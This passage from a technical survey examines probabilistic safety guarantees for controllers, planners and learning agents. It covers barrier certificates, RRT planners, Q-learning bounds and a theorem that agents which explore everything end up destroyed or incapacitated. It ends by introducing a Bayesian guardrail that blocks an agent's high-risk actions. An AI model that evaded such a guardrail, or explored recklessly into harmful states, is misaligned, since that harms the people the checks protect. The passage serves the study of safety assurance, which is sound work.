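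Neither version gives a deadline in seconds without a limit on message delays. Suppose 20 rounds involve 5,000 messages, and each message arrives within a millisecond except with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The chance that any message is late is at most 0.5 in a million. If each round takes at most four message delays and computing time is negligible, the computers agree within 80 milliseconds except with a probability of about 1.5 in a million.

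When message delays have a firm limit, deterministic protocols can also reach agreement. Ben-Or's approach has an advantage if that limit is wrong, because the decision is late but the computers never disagree. Aspnes describes a hybrid protocol by Aguilera and Toueg that decides quickly when a mechanism for detecting crashed computers works, and falls back on coin tosses when it doesn't.

### A ring that repairs itself

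A *self-stabilising* network returns to correct operation from any state, whatever fault caused it. Herman's protocol, from about 1990, does this for N machines in a ring. Holding a token might give a machine permission to use a shared radio channel, so there should be exactly one token. After a fault there may be several. At each step, every machine with a token either keeps it or passes it clockwise, with equal probability, and when two tokens meet, both are removed.

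The protocol never destroys the last token. Each machine stores one bit and holds a token if its bit equals that of its anticlockwise neighbour. The bits change value an even number of times around the ring, so if the number of machines, N, is odd, the number of tokens is also odd and cannot be zero.

The ring almost surely ends up with one token, but finding the worst average time took 25 years. The constant in front of N² fell from 2 in 2004 to about 0.156 in 2014. Bruna, Grigore and colleagues (2015), in *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture*, then proved that the average from any starting state is at most

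4N² / 27

steps. They constructed a quantity V from the gaps between tokens that falls by at least 1 per step on average until one token remains. V plus the number of steps taken is then a supermartingale, so the expected number of steps can't exceed the starting value of V, which is never more than 4N²/27. For three tokens with gaps a, b and c, the average is exactly 4abc/N, which is largest when the gaps are equal. In a ring of three machines with three tokens, all three survive a step only if every machine keeps its token or every machine passes it. This has probability 1/4, so the average is 4/3 steps, as the formula gives.

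A bound on the average can give a deadline through the *restart argument*. Let m be an upper bound on the expected time from every state. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the ring needs more than 2m steps is at most 1/2. If it still has several tokens at that point, it is in some state from which the expected time is again at most m, so the argument starts afresh. After k such blocks,

P( more than one token after 2mk steps ) ≤ 1/2ᵏ

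For a ring of 27 machines, m is 108 steps, and the chance that the ring has not recovered after 20 blocks, or 4,320 steps, is below one in a million. At 1,000 steps a second, those steps take 4.32 seconds.

The restart argument works only if m holds from every state. Suppose a process has a 1/n² chance of still running after n steps. It takes only 2.6 steps on average, so if the restart argument applied, 106 steps would be enough to reduce the chance that it is still running to one in a million. It actually needs 1,000. The argument fails because the average remaining time grows the longer the process has run, reaching about 1,000 steps after the first 1,000, so no single m covers every state.

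The 4.3-second figure also holds only if no new fault occurs during recovery. If faults occur at random once a day on average, the chance of one in that time is about 50 in a million, much larger than the one in a million from the protocol itself. While several tokens remain, several machines can transmit at once, so the result is a deadline claim about recovery, not a horizon claim about harm.

### What a vehicle's software lacks

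In all three cases, engineers know that the tail is exponential, can measure or calculate its constant, and can specify the operating conditions in which it holds. An autonomous vehicle's chips and internal network can meet the same requirements, but the software that interprets the road generally can't.

Lamport mentions video input as another case where a computer must make discrete decisions from continuous values. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations on each camera frame always produces its output on time. But near the boundary between "cross" and "wait", tiny changes in the image can flip the output from one frame to the next, and a car that followed every flip would keep switching between braking and accelerating. If the designers make the car wait for five identical outputs in a row, the wait again has no fixed limit.

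The chance that the wait continues may not fall exponentially with time. Suppose a vehicle misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person ten times in a row would be 10⁻¹⁰. The restart argument requires the chance of detection not to fall, however many misses came before. That is doubtful here, because a person missed nine times may look unlike anyone in the training data. If the network never recognises one pedestrian in 10,000, the chance of missing a pedestrian in every frame stays above 10⁻⁴ however many frames the vehicle waits. Some route planners search at random and can also answer late, for different reasons.

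The constant is also harder to measure. A flip-flop on a test bench produces two million difficult cases a second, all of the same kind, whereas a test fleet rarely meets difficult pedestrians, and they differ in ways that nobody has listed. Testers have no equation like the one for the flip-flop's voltage to help them extrapolate from the common cases to the rare ones.

A chip's makers can specify an operating range of voltage and temperature, and a regulator can keep the voltage within that range. A vehicle's makers specify an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed the vehicle, but they cannot control what other road users do there. They also change the software, and a failure rate measured on the old version may no longer apply after an update.

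## How can a controller be shown safe for a fixed period?

The motion of a vehicle or robot can often be described by an equation, as a flip-flop's voltage can, although the software that interprets the road cannot. If engineers can describe how the machine moves at each step and how random disturbances affect it, they can look for a *certificate*, a function that assigns a number to every state of the machine. The function is chosen so that proving a condition on single steps also proves a claim about a whole run.

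### Barrier functions

The idea goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's work on stability in the 1890s. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction. Because its energy never rises, we know it will stay in the bowl without having to calculate its path. This argument fails if the marble is kicked at random, because a kick can add energy. In *Stochastic Stability and Control* (1967), Harold Kushner worked instead with the expected value of an energy-like function. In *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025), Xue, Ong and colleagues credit Kushner's work with inspiring later certificates for fixed periods.

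A *barrier function* B has to meet four conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- B is at most η in every state where the machine may start.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is at most its present value plus c.

It follows that

P( unsafe state within T steps ) ≤ η + cT

To prove this, suppose the run stops at the first unsafe state, so B keeps its value from then on. The expected value of B is at most η at the start and rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most η + cT. If the machine has reached an unsafe state by then, B is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is therefore at most the expected value of B, which gives a horizon claim with δ = η + cT. If c is zero, the bound is η for all time, which also follows from Ville's inequality.

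*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) uses a test system that can be pictured as a robot on a ledge two metres wide. The robot starts within 25 centimetres of the centre line. At each step, a normally distributed kick with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres moves it sideways, and it never corrects its position. Its true chance of staying on the ledge for ten steps is 0.9884 from the worst starting point.

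A barrier for this robot is easy to find by hand. Let x be its distance from the centre line in metres and let B = x². Then B is at least 1 beyond the edges and at most 0.0625 at the start. A kick adds its variance, 0.01, to the expected value of x², so c = 0.01, and the chance of a fall within ten steps is at most

0.0625 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1625

The bound is correct, but it is 14 times the true risk of 0.0116.

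A more obvious choice is the yes-or-no barrier, which is 1 off the ledge and 0 on it. η is then zero, but c has to be large enough for the worst position. A robot at the edge has about an even chance of falling at the next step, so c is about 0.5. Over ten steps this gives a bound of about 5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The ranking reverses for the earlier ledge robot, whose controller returns it to the centre line after every kick, and the yes-or-no barrier gives the better bound. The edges are 50 centimetres away, so the chance that the next kick throws the robot off is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ from any position, and this is the value of c for the yes-or-no barrier. The squared distance, scaled to reach 1 at the edge, has c = 0.04 and gives no useful bound after 25 steps. The bound therefore depends on the choice of barrier as well as on the robot.

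### What an hour costs

The bound adds c for every step, and a controller takes many steps. At ten steps a second, an hour contains 36,000. To keep the risk within the European Union's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour (counting every fall as a death), c can be at most

10⁻⁷ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹²

and even that leaves nothing for η. General-purpose optimisation software usually accepts a condition as satisfied when it holds to within about 10⁻⁸, so rounding alone could use up the budget thousands of times over.

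The simple robot that returns to the centre line would meet the target if the edges were 70 centimetres away instead of 50, because a normally distributed kick exceeds seven standard deviations only 2.6 times in a trillion. But an engineer who measured kicks ten times a second would need more than a thousand years to see one that large, so the figure depends on kicks remaining normally distributed far beyond the range of any data.

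### Grids instead of barriers

A computer can also calculate the risk more directly, by working backwards from the end of the period. With no steps left, the chance of a fall is 1 if the robot is off the ledge and 0 if it is still on it. With one step left, the chance is the average of those values over all the places where the next kick may put the robot. The computer repeats this averaging for each earlier step until it reaches the start. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that a barrier function is a shortcut that replaces the exact chance at each stage with a value at least as high.

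The exact calculation would need a value for each of infinitely many positions, so a *finite abstraction* divides the positions into cells. For each pair of cells, the computer finds the lowest and highest chance of moving from one to the other, over all the positions in the starting cell. It then works backwards, using the worst combination these ranges allow to get an upper limit on the risk and the best combination to get a lower limit. Byl and Tedrake's calculation for the rimless wheel also used a grid, but these ranges limit the error from the grid.

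For the robot that never corrects its position, Laurenti and Lahijanian report the following guarantees over ten steps.

| Method | Guaranteed chance of staying on the ledge |
|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 12 or 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural-network barrier | 0.802 |
| Grid with 10-centimetre cells | 0.751 |
| Grid with 2-centimetre cells | 0.975 |
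| True chance | 0.9884 |

The first row is odd because x², a polynomial of degree 2, guarantees 0.8375, but the software apparently failed to find it. A weak certificate can therefore result from a poor search and does not necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous.

More complicated polynomials do not improve the guarantee beyond 0.8386, whereas the grid's guarantee approaches the true value as the cells shrink. If the designer has not yet fixed the controller, the grid can also identify the safest action in each cell, and these choices approach the best possible ones. Barrier functions offer no such assurance, mainly because c must cover the worst position at every step.

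The drawback of the grid is that it grows rapidly with the number of quantities tracked. The ledge needs 100 cells of 2 centimetres, but a machine with four quantities, each divided as finely, needs 100 million cells, and one with six needs a trillion. The computer must solve a small optimisation problem for every cell at every step, so an hour of operation with four quantities would require solving 3.6 trillion problems. A barrier requires solving one large problem, but that also becomes rapidly harder as the number of quantities grows.

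The grid gives both a lower and an upper limit on the chance of staying safe, but the usual kind of barrier gives only a lower one. An assessor who sees only a guarantee of 0.84 can't tell whether the true chance is 0.85 or 0.99. Barrier-like functions can also give an upper limit, but earlier versions had to stay below some fixed value. That rules out all polynomials except constants if the machine's state is unbounded, for example because a normally distributed disturbance could move it any distance. Xue and colleagues show that in the step-by-step case a constant gives an upper limit of 1 or more, which is uninformative. Their new conditions drop the requirement, so standard software can search for polynomials again. For machines that move continuously, they also derive a lower limit on the chance of reaching a target by a deadline without entering an unsafe state on the way, which combines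 a deadline claim and a horizon claim.

### Certificates for reaching a goal

A different function can prove that a desired event will happen. A function V is a *ranking supermartingale* if it is never negative and its expected value falls by at least ε at every step until the robot reaches its dock. The quantity that Bruna and colleagues built for the ring of tokens is an example, with ε = 1.

Let V₀ be the starting value and τ the number of steps to the dock. The argument that bounded the ring's average recovery time then gives

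E[τ] ≤ V₀ / ε

A time with a finite average is finite with probability one, so the robot almost surely arrives. Here one function supplies both a limit guarantee and a bound on the expected time. Markov's inequality turns that bound into a deadline claim:

P( τ > t ) ≤ V₀ / εt

Suppose the robot starts 20 metres from its dock and moves at least 10 centimetres closer per step on average. It arrives within 200 steps on average, or 20 seconds at ten steps a second. But for a δ of one in a million, the formula gives a deadline of 200 million steps, or 231 days.

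A limit on how far the robot can move in one step improves this enormously. If each change in V lies within a range of width w, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for supermartingales gives, for any t above V₀/ε,

P( τ > t ) ≤ exp( −2(εt − V₀)² / tw² )

If each step takes the robot at most 60 centimetres nearer the goal or 40 centimetres further away, w is 1 metre, and the deadline for one in a million falls to about 1,053 steps, or 105 seconds. Zhi and colleagues apply the same inequality with the unsafe region as the "goal", to put an upper limit on how long a badly controlled system can stay out of it.

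A ranking supermartingale does not restrict the robot's path to the dock, which might cross a staircase. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) combines the two kinds of function. Its function V starts low, is high in unsafe states and falls on average until the robot reaches its target. If V is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in every unsafe state, the robot reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 99%. A second pair of levels of V, inside the target, limits the chance that the robot later leaves.

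Their definition lets the expected rate of fall shrink over time, as long as the rate summed over all time is infinite. That is enough for a limit guarantee, but it can make the time bound too long to be useful. Suppose V starts at 1 and falls at an expected rate of 1/(1 + t) after t seconds. The chance that the robot has neither reached its target nor strayed up to level 100 is then at most 1/ln(1 + t), which drops to 1% only after about 2.7 × 10⁴³ seconds. With a constant rate of 0.1 a second, the bound drops to 1% after 1,000 seconds.

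Neustroev and colleagues developed the method because a certificate for separate steps gives no formal guarantee for a machine that moves continuously. A robot can leave the ledge and return between two steps. On the two-metre ledge, replacing the separate kicks with continuous jostling of the same overall spread raises the chance of leaving at some moment from 1.2% to about 1.8%. The equations for continuous motion can also differ from those for separate steps. A position error that halves at every step shrinks to about 0.1% of its original size in ten steps, but one that shrinks continuously at a rate of one half per unit of time is still at 0.7% after ten units.

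### Neural controllers

Many robots now use a neural network to choose each action, and nobody can write down a barrier for such a controller by inspection. Researchers therefore train a second network to act as the barrier. A training program adjusts this network until it meets the conditions at a sample of states, and a checking program then looks for states where the conditions fail. Any it finds are added to the sample, and the process repeats until the check succeeds or time runs out.

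The tool that Zhi and colleagues built in 2024 has three stages, each with a different kind of barrier. The strictest barrier, for almost-sure safety, must be at most 0 at the start and above 0 in unsafe states, and no noise can make it rise above 0 as the system runs. For bounds over all time, the tool uses a barrier with c = 0 for one side and a companion function for the other. For bounds over a fixed number of steps T, it uses formulas such as η + cT.

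The experiments covered four standard problems: balancing a pole on a moving cart, swinging up a pendulum, steadying a cart on a spring, and controlling a small mathematical system called B1. The controllers were neural networks with two or three layers of 100 to 200 neurons, and the systems had two to four state variables. The noise was an error in the controller's reading of each variable, uniformly distributed between −r and r.

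For the pole with r = 0.01 and the cart on a spring with r = 0.02, no simulated run failed, but the tool could not find a barrier of the strictest kind. It found a relaxed version, which requires only that two safe steps in a row always lead to a third. At higher noise levels, some simulated runs failed and the tool could not find a strict barrier, so it calculated lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe run. The simulated frequencies of safe runs lay between these bounds.

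Searching for a lower bound over all time took from under five minutes for the cart on a spring to 39 minutes for the pole. The relaxed version was 25% faster on average but gave looser bounds, because it allows a risk of 2B + c instead of B, where B is taken at the start. Zhi and colleagues also added a reward in training for bounds close to the simulated frequencies. They report that this improved the lower bounds by 47.5%, but they call that figure the maximum in one place and the average in another.

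Two parts of the method need repair before an assessor could rely on them. The checking program tests a grid of states and requires a safety margin at each one that is large enough to cover the states in between. But where B is at its lowest, its expected value can't fall any further, so the check can't confirm a c much below the margin. With states 0.001 apart and moderately sensitive networks, the smallest possible c might be 0.006, which gives no bound after 167 steps. Confirming c = 2.8 × 10⁻¹² would take a grid two billion times finer in every direction. The infinite-time bound needs a different check, because it requires c = 0, which this one can't confirm on any grid.

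The other problem is in a finite-time formula whose bound levels off exponentially instead of growing by c a step. Zhi and colleagues found it tighter than η + cT over longer periods. For the robot on the one-metre ledge with the yes-or-no barrier, the formula as printed can give an upper bound of about 6 in 10 million on the chance of a fall, for any number of steps. But that robot is certain to fall eventually, even if no kick can exceed a metre. The proof wrongly assumes that the expected value of B keeps shrinking after the run has stopped at an unsafe state. The simpler bound η + cT does not have this problem.

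### Where does the noise model come from?

Every calculation of c so far has used a known distribution for the disturbances, and critics can fairly say that this assumes the answer. The robot with edges 70 centimetres away met the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. But suppose that one kick in a million comes from a different source, such as a slammed door, with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres instead of 10. About 2% of these kicks are big enough to throw the robot over an edge. They raise its risk to 7 in 10,000 per hour, about 7,000 times the target. A test of 100,000 kicks would have only about a 10% chance of including any from the new source.

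Wu and colleagues use recorded disturbances instead of an assumed distribution to certify that the system reaches a robust invariant set, where it stays safe. They look for a function that, under each recorded disturbance, grows by a fixed factor at every step until the system reaches the set. Because the function has a maximum, the system must reach the set within a limited number of steps, K.

The guarantee that comes out is *probably approximately correct*, a term from the theory of machine learning, and it contains two probabilities. The "probably" is about the recorded sample. With at least a chance of 1 − α, the sample is good enough that the method does not accept a false certificate. The "approximately" is about the future. If the certificate is sound, each step fails to make the required progress with probability at most p, so the system reaches the invariant set, and stays safe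 for ever, with probability at least

(1 − p)ᴷ

The abstract of the paper gives this figure as 1 − p, but the theorem has the power K. To earn the guarantee, the makers need at least

(2/p) × ( ln(1/α) + m )

independent samples, where m is the number of coefficients that the method adjusts.

With p = 0.03, α = 0.001 and m = 16, that comes to about 1,530 samples. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, with the same p and α, the invariant set covers a tenth of the safe region, but the certificates extend to 87% of it. The guaranteed chance of staying safe forever is 0.97², or 94%, from a starting point two steps from the invariant set, and 63% from points 15 steps away. An earlier method from the same group covers almost the entire region, but its guarantee shrinks with every step of operation and is close to zero after 100. On all nine test systems, which had up to six quantities, the new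 method certified a larger region at a safety level of 80% than methods that plan for the worst disturbance at every step. It took between 23 seconds and 16 minutes.

An assessor should be careful about merging the two probabilities into one figure. The 99.9% is a statistical confidence level, which means that at most one sample in a thousand would lead the method to accept a false certificate, not that 99.9% of accepted certificates are true. If the makers draw a new sample whenever the method refuses, and try up to ten samples in all, the chance of accepting a false certificate can rise to 1 in 100.

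The probabilities also differ greatly in how many samples they require. If the makers want the risk over all time to be below 10⁻⁷ with K = 2, p is 5 × 10⁻⁸ and they need about 920 million samples, or nearly three years of recording at ten a second. Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.99999% adds 40% to that, because the number of samples depends on the logarithm of α, whereas a tenfold cut in p requires ten times as many samples. Three years is short compared with the ten million hours in which the EU figure allows one death. Recording takes less time because the makers sample the disturbances, which occur at every step, and use the equations of motion to predict which of them would be harmful. But the software would have to satisfy a condition for each of the 920 million samples, and a suitable function may not exist.

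The samples replace only one of the method's assumptions. The makers must still know the range of the disturbances, and the claim about all time depends on that range. Even if 1,530 samples all lie within it, the data are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a disturbance outside it about every 500 steps, or 50 seconds. The disturbances must also be independent from one step to the next, but a five-second gust of wind pushes the robot the same way for 50 steps. Samples from calm days are poor evidence of how often such gusts occur.

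Finally, the makers must know the equations of motion. Other sample-based methods can work with less knowledge of the machine, but according to Wu and colleagues they typically need a limit on how sharply its behaviour can change between nearby states. Engineers can often find such a limit for a cart on a spring, but finding one is much harder for a vehicle whose next move depends on how its vision system classifies a pedestrian.

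## What do convergence proofs for robot planners and learning systems say about behaviour now?

A certificate covers an already designed controller, but many robots also search for a new route several times a second or change their behaviour as they learn. The best-known theorems about planning and learning software describe what happens after unlimited searching or unlimited experience. By themselves, they give no probability for a plan due in 100 milliseconds or for a robot's first year of learning.

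### Growing a tree

Suppose a delivery robot finds a trolley parked across its usual route. It can use a map to check whether a short straight move would hit anything. One common way to find a path is a *rapidly exploring random tree* (RRT), which Steven LaValle and James Kuffner developed around 2000.

1. The tree starts as a single point, the robot's present position.
2. The planner picks a point in the room at random.
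3. It finds the point of the tree that is nearest to the random point.
4. From there it takes a step of limited length towards the random point.
5. If the step hits nothing, the planner adds it to the tree as a new branch.

The planner repeats steps 2 to 5 until a branch reaches the goal. The method also works for a robot arm if each "point" lists all the joint angles. For an arm with six joints, the planner then searches a six-dimensional space.

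RRT is *probabilistically complete*. If some path to the goal keeps a fixed distance from every obstacle, the chance that the tree has reached the goal after n samples tends to 1. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as success in the limit of large sampling budgets. A stronger version, which Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, restate, puts the chance of failure after n samples below

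e^(−an) for all n > n₀

The flip-flop had the same kind of exponential tail. Engineers can measure a flip-flop's time constant, but this theorem proves only that suitable values of a and n₀ exist for each room and goal. Without those values, it gives no deadline. RRT also never reports that no path exists, so if a search has found nothing after 100 milliseconds, it may need more time or there may be no path to find.

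RRT also tends to find roundabout paths. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that under mild conditions the cost of its best path converges almost surely to a value above the optimum. Their own algorithm, RRT*, corrects this. When it adds a new point, it looks at all the tree points within a certain radius and connects the new point through whichever of them gives the cheapest route from the start. It then reroutes the others through the new point if that makes their routes cheaper. If Yₙ is the cost of the best path after n samples and c_min the lowest possible cost, then

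P( Yₙ → c_min as n → ∞ ) = 1

They also proved that the probability of having found an optimal path after any finite number of samples is zero, provided that the optimal paths together have zero volume. The path a planner has found after 100 milliseconds is therefore almost surely not optimal, and the theorem doesn't limit how much worse it can be.

This has limited bearing on safety, because all the algorithms that Karaman and Frazzoli study return only paths free of collisions on the map, however early the search stops. A long detour is usually a nuisance rather than a hazard. The safety case has to bound the chance that the robot has no path by the deadline. RRT* doesn't help with that because, given the same random samples, it finds its first path at the same sample as RRT, after more computation.

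"Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT*" (2019) reported an apparent logical gap in the original proof, published eight years earlier. In d dimensions, the original connection radius shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/d) as the number of samples n grows, while the replacement proof requires a slightly larger radius, with the exponent 1/(d + 1). The original radius may well be sufficient, since it has worked in practice, but the 2019 paper left the question open. A manufacturer whose safety case cited the theorem would have had to change either the software or the argument.

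### Plans with a deadline

Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation*, give a proof from which a reader can calculate a deadline. Scale the search space to a cube with sides of length 1. Suppose that a path of length L exists whose *clearance*, the distance to the nearest obstacle, is at least w, and that the goal region and the tree's steps are no smaller than w. Now place m = 5L/w balls of radius w/5 in a chain along the path. If the tree has reached one ball and a random sample lands in the next, the tree can connect to the sample without leaving the clear space around the path. The chance p of such a sample is the volume of the ball. After m of these successes the tree has certainly reached the goal, so

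P( no path after k samples ) ≤ P( fewer than m successes in k trials )

where each trial succeeds with probability p.

For L = 1 and w = 0.1 in two dimensions, the chance of failure drops to one in a million after about 73,000 samples. At an assumed rate of a million samples a second, this takes 73 milliseconds, which meets the deadline. With a clearance of 0.05, it takes about half a second. In six dimensions with a clearance of 0.1, it takes 2.8 × 10¹¹ samples, or about three days. A real search usually finishes much sooner because the tree can reach the goal without visiting every ball, but the proof does not account for this.

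Tsao, Solovey and Pavone (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets*, obtain far smaller sample counts by choosing the sample points deliberately instead of at random. They study a roadmap planner, which spreads points over the whole space, joins neighbouring points by straight lines that hit nothing, and looks for a route along the lines. If the designers place the points so that no part of the space is far from one, the roadmap contains a route whenever a path with clearance w exists, so the failure probability is zero. If the roadmap contains no route, that proves no such path exists, which RRT can never do.

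The table's figures for the random tree are calculated from the bound of Kleinbort and colleagues, for a path of length 1 and a failure probability of one in a million. The other two columns come from Tsao and colleagues.

| Clearance | Dimensions | Random tree, samples | Fixed roadmap, points that suffice | Fixed roadmap, proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 120 million | 20,411 | 82 |
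| 0.1 | 6 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 million | 4,313 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 3.1 × 10⁹ | 410,000 | 2,983 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 567 million | 786,000 |

A roadmap point takes more computing time than a tree sample because the planner must check the lines from it to many neighbours. Tsao and colleagues consider real-time use possible when the clearance is about 0.25, where fewer than 9,000 points suffice in six dimensions. With a clearance of 0.1, they recommend building the roadmap in advance, which makes sense only if the obstacles don't move. A five-dimensional maze with passages 0.01 wide requires at least 9.2 billion points, however they are placed, which is more than they thought a computer could store.

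Later work has reduced the required sample counts without changing how they grow. In six dimensions, the "staggered grid" in *Near-Optimal Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Finite Sampling* (2020) uses roughly 30 times the proven minimum number of samples. Panasoff and Solovey (2025), in *Effective Sampling for Robot Motion Planning Through the Lens of Lattices*, arrange the samples in a pattern that generalises the hexagonal grid, and report planning at least ten times as fast as with the staggered grid. Random roadmaps have proved harder to analyse. *Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP* (2024) gives a numerical bound for them that is tightest in two dimensions and loosens in higher ones.

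All these results require a value for the clearance, which nobody knows before the search. Designers can instead choose one by having the robot treat any gap narrower than a stated width as closed. The guarantee then holds for every room, but the robot will more often find no way through.

The results above also assume that the robot can move in a straight line in any direction, which a car cannot do. According to *Dispersive Forward Tree Search for Optimal Control* (2026), planners for machines without this ability have the same guarantees if they can compute the best connection between any two states, but this is difficult for many machines. Kleinbort and colleagues prove probabilistic completeness without requiring such connections, under mild conditions on the dynamics, but they also cite a 2014 finding that one variant in the original RRT paper lacks this property.

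Even a high probability of meeting each deadline may not be enough for software that runs constantly. A robot that replans ten times a second for 2,000 hours a year makes 72 million plans. If each plan has a one-in-a-million chance of being late, about 72 will be late each year, so the robot needs a fallback, such as following its last plan to a safe stopping place.

### Learning from rewards

A planner has a map, but a learning robot may have to discover what its actions do. In *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the robot keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total future reward if the robot takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its value, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so the robot in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. After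 each step, with reward r and new state s′, it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − uₙ) Q(s, a) + uₙ ( r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) )

Here uₙ is the size of the nth adjustment to that entry. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the whole table converges almost surely to the correct values if the following conditions hold.

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
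- The chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, and never changes.
- The robot tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the adjustments uₙ add up to infinity but their squares have a finite total.

These conditions barely constrain how long learning takes, as a small example shows. Suppose there is one state, one action and no reward, so the correct value is 0, and the estimate starts at 1 with γ = 0.99. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.01uₙ. If uₙ = 1/n, the error shrinks roughly like n^(−0.01) and takes about 10³⁰ updates to halve. If uₙ = 1/(1 + 0.01n), the error after n updates is exactly 1/(1 + 0.01n), so it halves after 100 updates. Both choices satisfy the theorem's conditions. Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour showed in 2003 that with uₙ = 1/n the learning time can grow exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1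 − γ).

With well-chosen adjustments, the growth is polynomial. Gen Li, Changxiao Cai and colleagues proved in 2021 that to get every entry within ε of its correct value with high probability, Q-learning needs on the order of

(number of state–action pairs) / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² )

samples, ignoring logarithms, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a simulator can supply a sample for any pair on request. The best possible method needs a third power in place of the fourth. For a building with 1,000 positions, four actions and γ = 0.99, an accuracy of ε = 1 takes about 4 × 10¹¹ samples, leaving out constants. With γ = 0.999 it takes 10,000 times as many.

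That accuracy would also be too coarse for safety. Values in this example can reach 100, so if a fall ends all future reward, a 1% chance of falling changes a value by at most 1. The table therefore could not be used to distinguish a safe action from one that causes a fall once in 100 tries. Detecting a one-in-a-million risk requires ε = 0.0001 and 100 million times as many samples.

A robot that learns by walking around cannot sample state-action pairs at will, so the bound depends on the pair it tries least often. If that pair comes up once in a million steps, the same formula gives 10¹⁴ steps, or about 300,000 years at ten steps a second.

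Neri and colleagues, who proved the general theorem that turns a regularity modulus into a rate of convergence, also derive rates for a classical theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky on learning by successive corrections. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they suggest extending the approach to an older theorem that researchers use to prove convergence for algorithms based on dynamic programming, such as Q-learning.

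### Trying everything

The condition that the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often conflicts with safety. If stepping forward at the edge of a staircase causes a fall with some fixed probability above zero, a robot that tries this infinitely often will, with probability one, fall infinitely often. For the condition to hold, somebody must also carry the robot back up after each fall. If a fall destroys the robot, it can't try anything again, and the condition fails.

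Exploring less and less often does not remove the conflict. Suppose that on its nth visit to the edge, the robot chooses at random among four actions with probability 1/n, and otherwise takes the best action it knows, which is never the step forward. The chance that it steps off on that visit is 1/(4n). Summed over all visits, these chances are infinite, as the theorem requires. At 1,000 visits a year, the robot has an 85% chance of stepping off at least once in the first year and a 44% chance of doing so in the following nine years.

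If the robot explores with probability 1/n² instead, the probabilities add up to a finite number. It has a 36% chance of ever stepping off, and at most a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing so after the first year. But it almost surely tries the action only finitely many times, so the convergence theorem no longer applies. The designers could also forbid the forward action at the edge and let the robot learn about the other actions, as long as they know beforehand which actions are dangerous.

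Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general version of this conflict. They consider an agent that must learn to do well in any environment that a computer program with access to random numbers could simulate. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its expected future reward almost surely approaches the best that is still achievable from its current situation. An agent broken by a fall down the stairs can meet this standard, because its reward is compared only with what it can still achieve in that state.

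The argument starts with an agent that at some point gives up trying a certain course of action. Some environment in the class matches everything the agent has seen so far, except that this course of action would lead to near-maximal reward for ever. In that environment the agent never becomes optimal. An agent with the guarantee must therefore keep trying everything, whatever environment it is really in. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it eventually causes every conceivable event either to happen or to become inaccessible, meaning, roughly, out of its reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent that can no longer reach a staircase, a road or a power switch can't do much else. (They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the ability.)

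The theorem relies on a "No Heaven" assumption, which excludes true environments that offer near-maximal reward for ever. An agent that recognised such an environment could stop exploring, because it would have almost nothing to gain. Cohen and colleagues add that their results apply to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without the assumption.

The easiest premise to reject is the breadth of the class of environments. Engineers who know that nothing good lies at the bottom of the stairwell can exclude the environments in which something does, so the agent has no reason to look there. Many researchers instead assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues think has distracted the field from dangerous environments. They propose an agent that explores by handing control to a human mentor, with the more modest guarantee that its performance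 approaches the mentor's.

The theorem is also a limit result. Such an agent is destroyed or incapacitated with probability one, but the theorem gives no time by which this happens. Cohen and colleagues show that a proof of the agent's eventual optimality is no evidence that it won't destroy itself this year, but they do not show that it is likely to.

### A cautious committee of theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a *guardrail*, a program that estimates the chance of harm from each action before the agent takes it and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C. Nobody knows the correct theory of how the world works, so the guardrail holds a list of theories. Each has a *prior*, its probability before any data arrive, and a *posterior*, its probability after the guardrail has updated on the data by Bayes'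 rule. The guardrail relies on a pessimistic theory that is still plausible, rather than averaging over all of them. Bengio and colleagues prove two kinds of bound for this guardrail.

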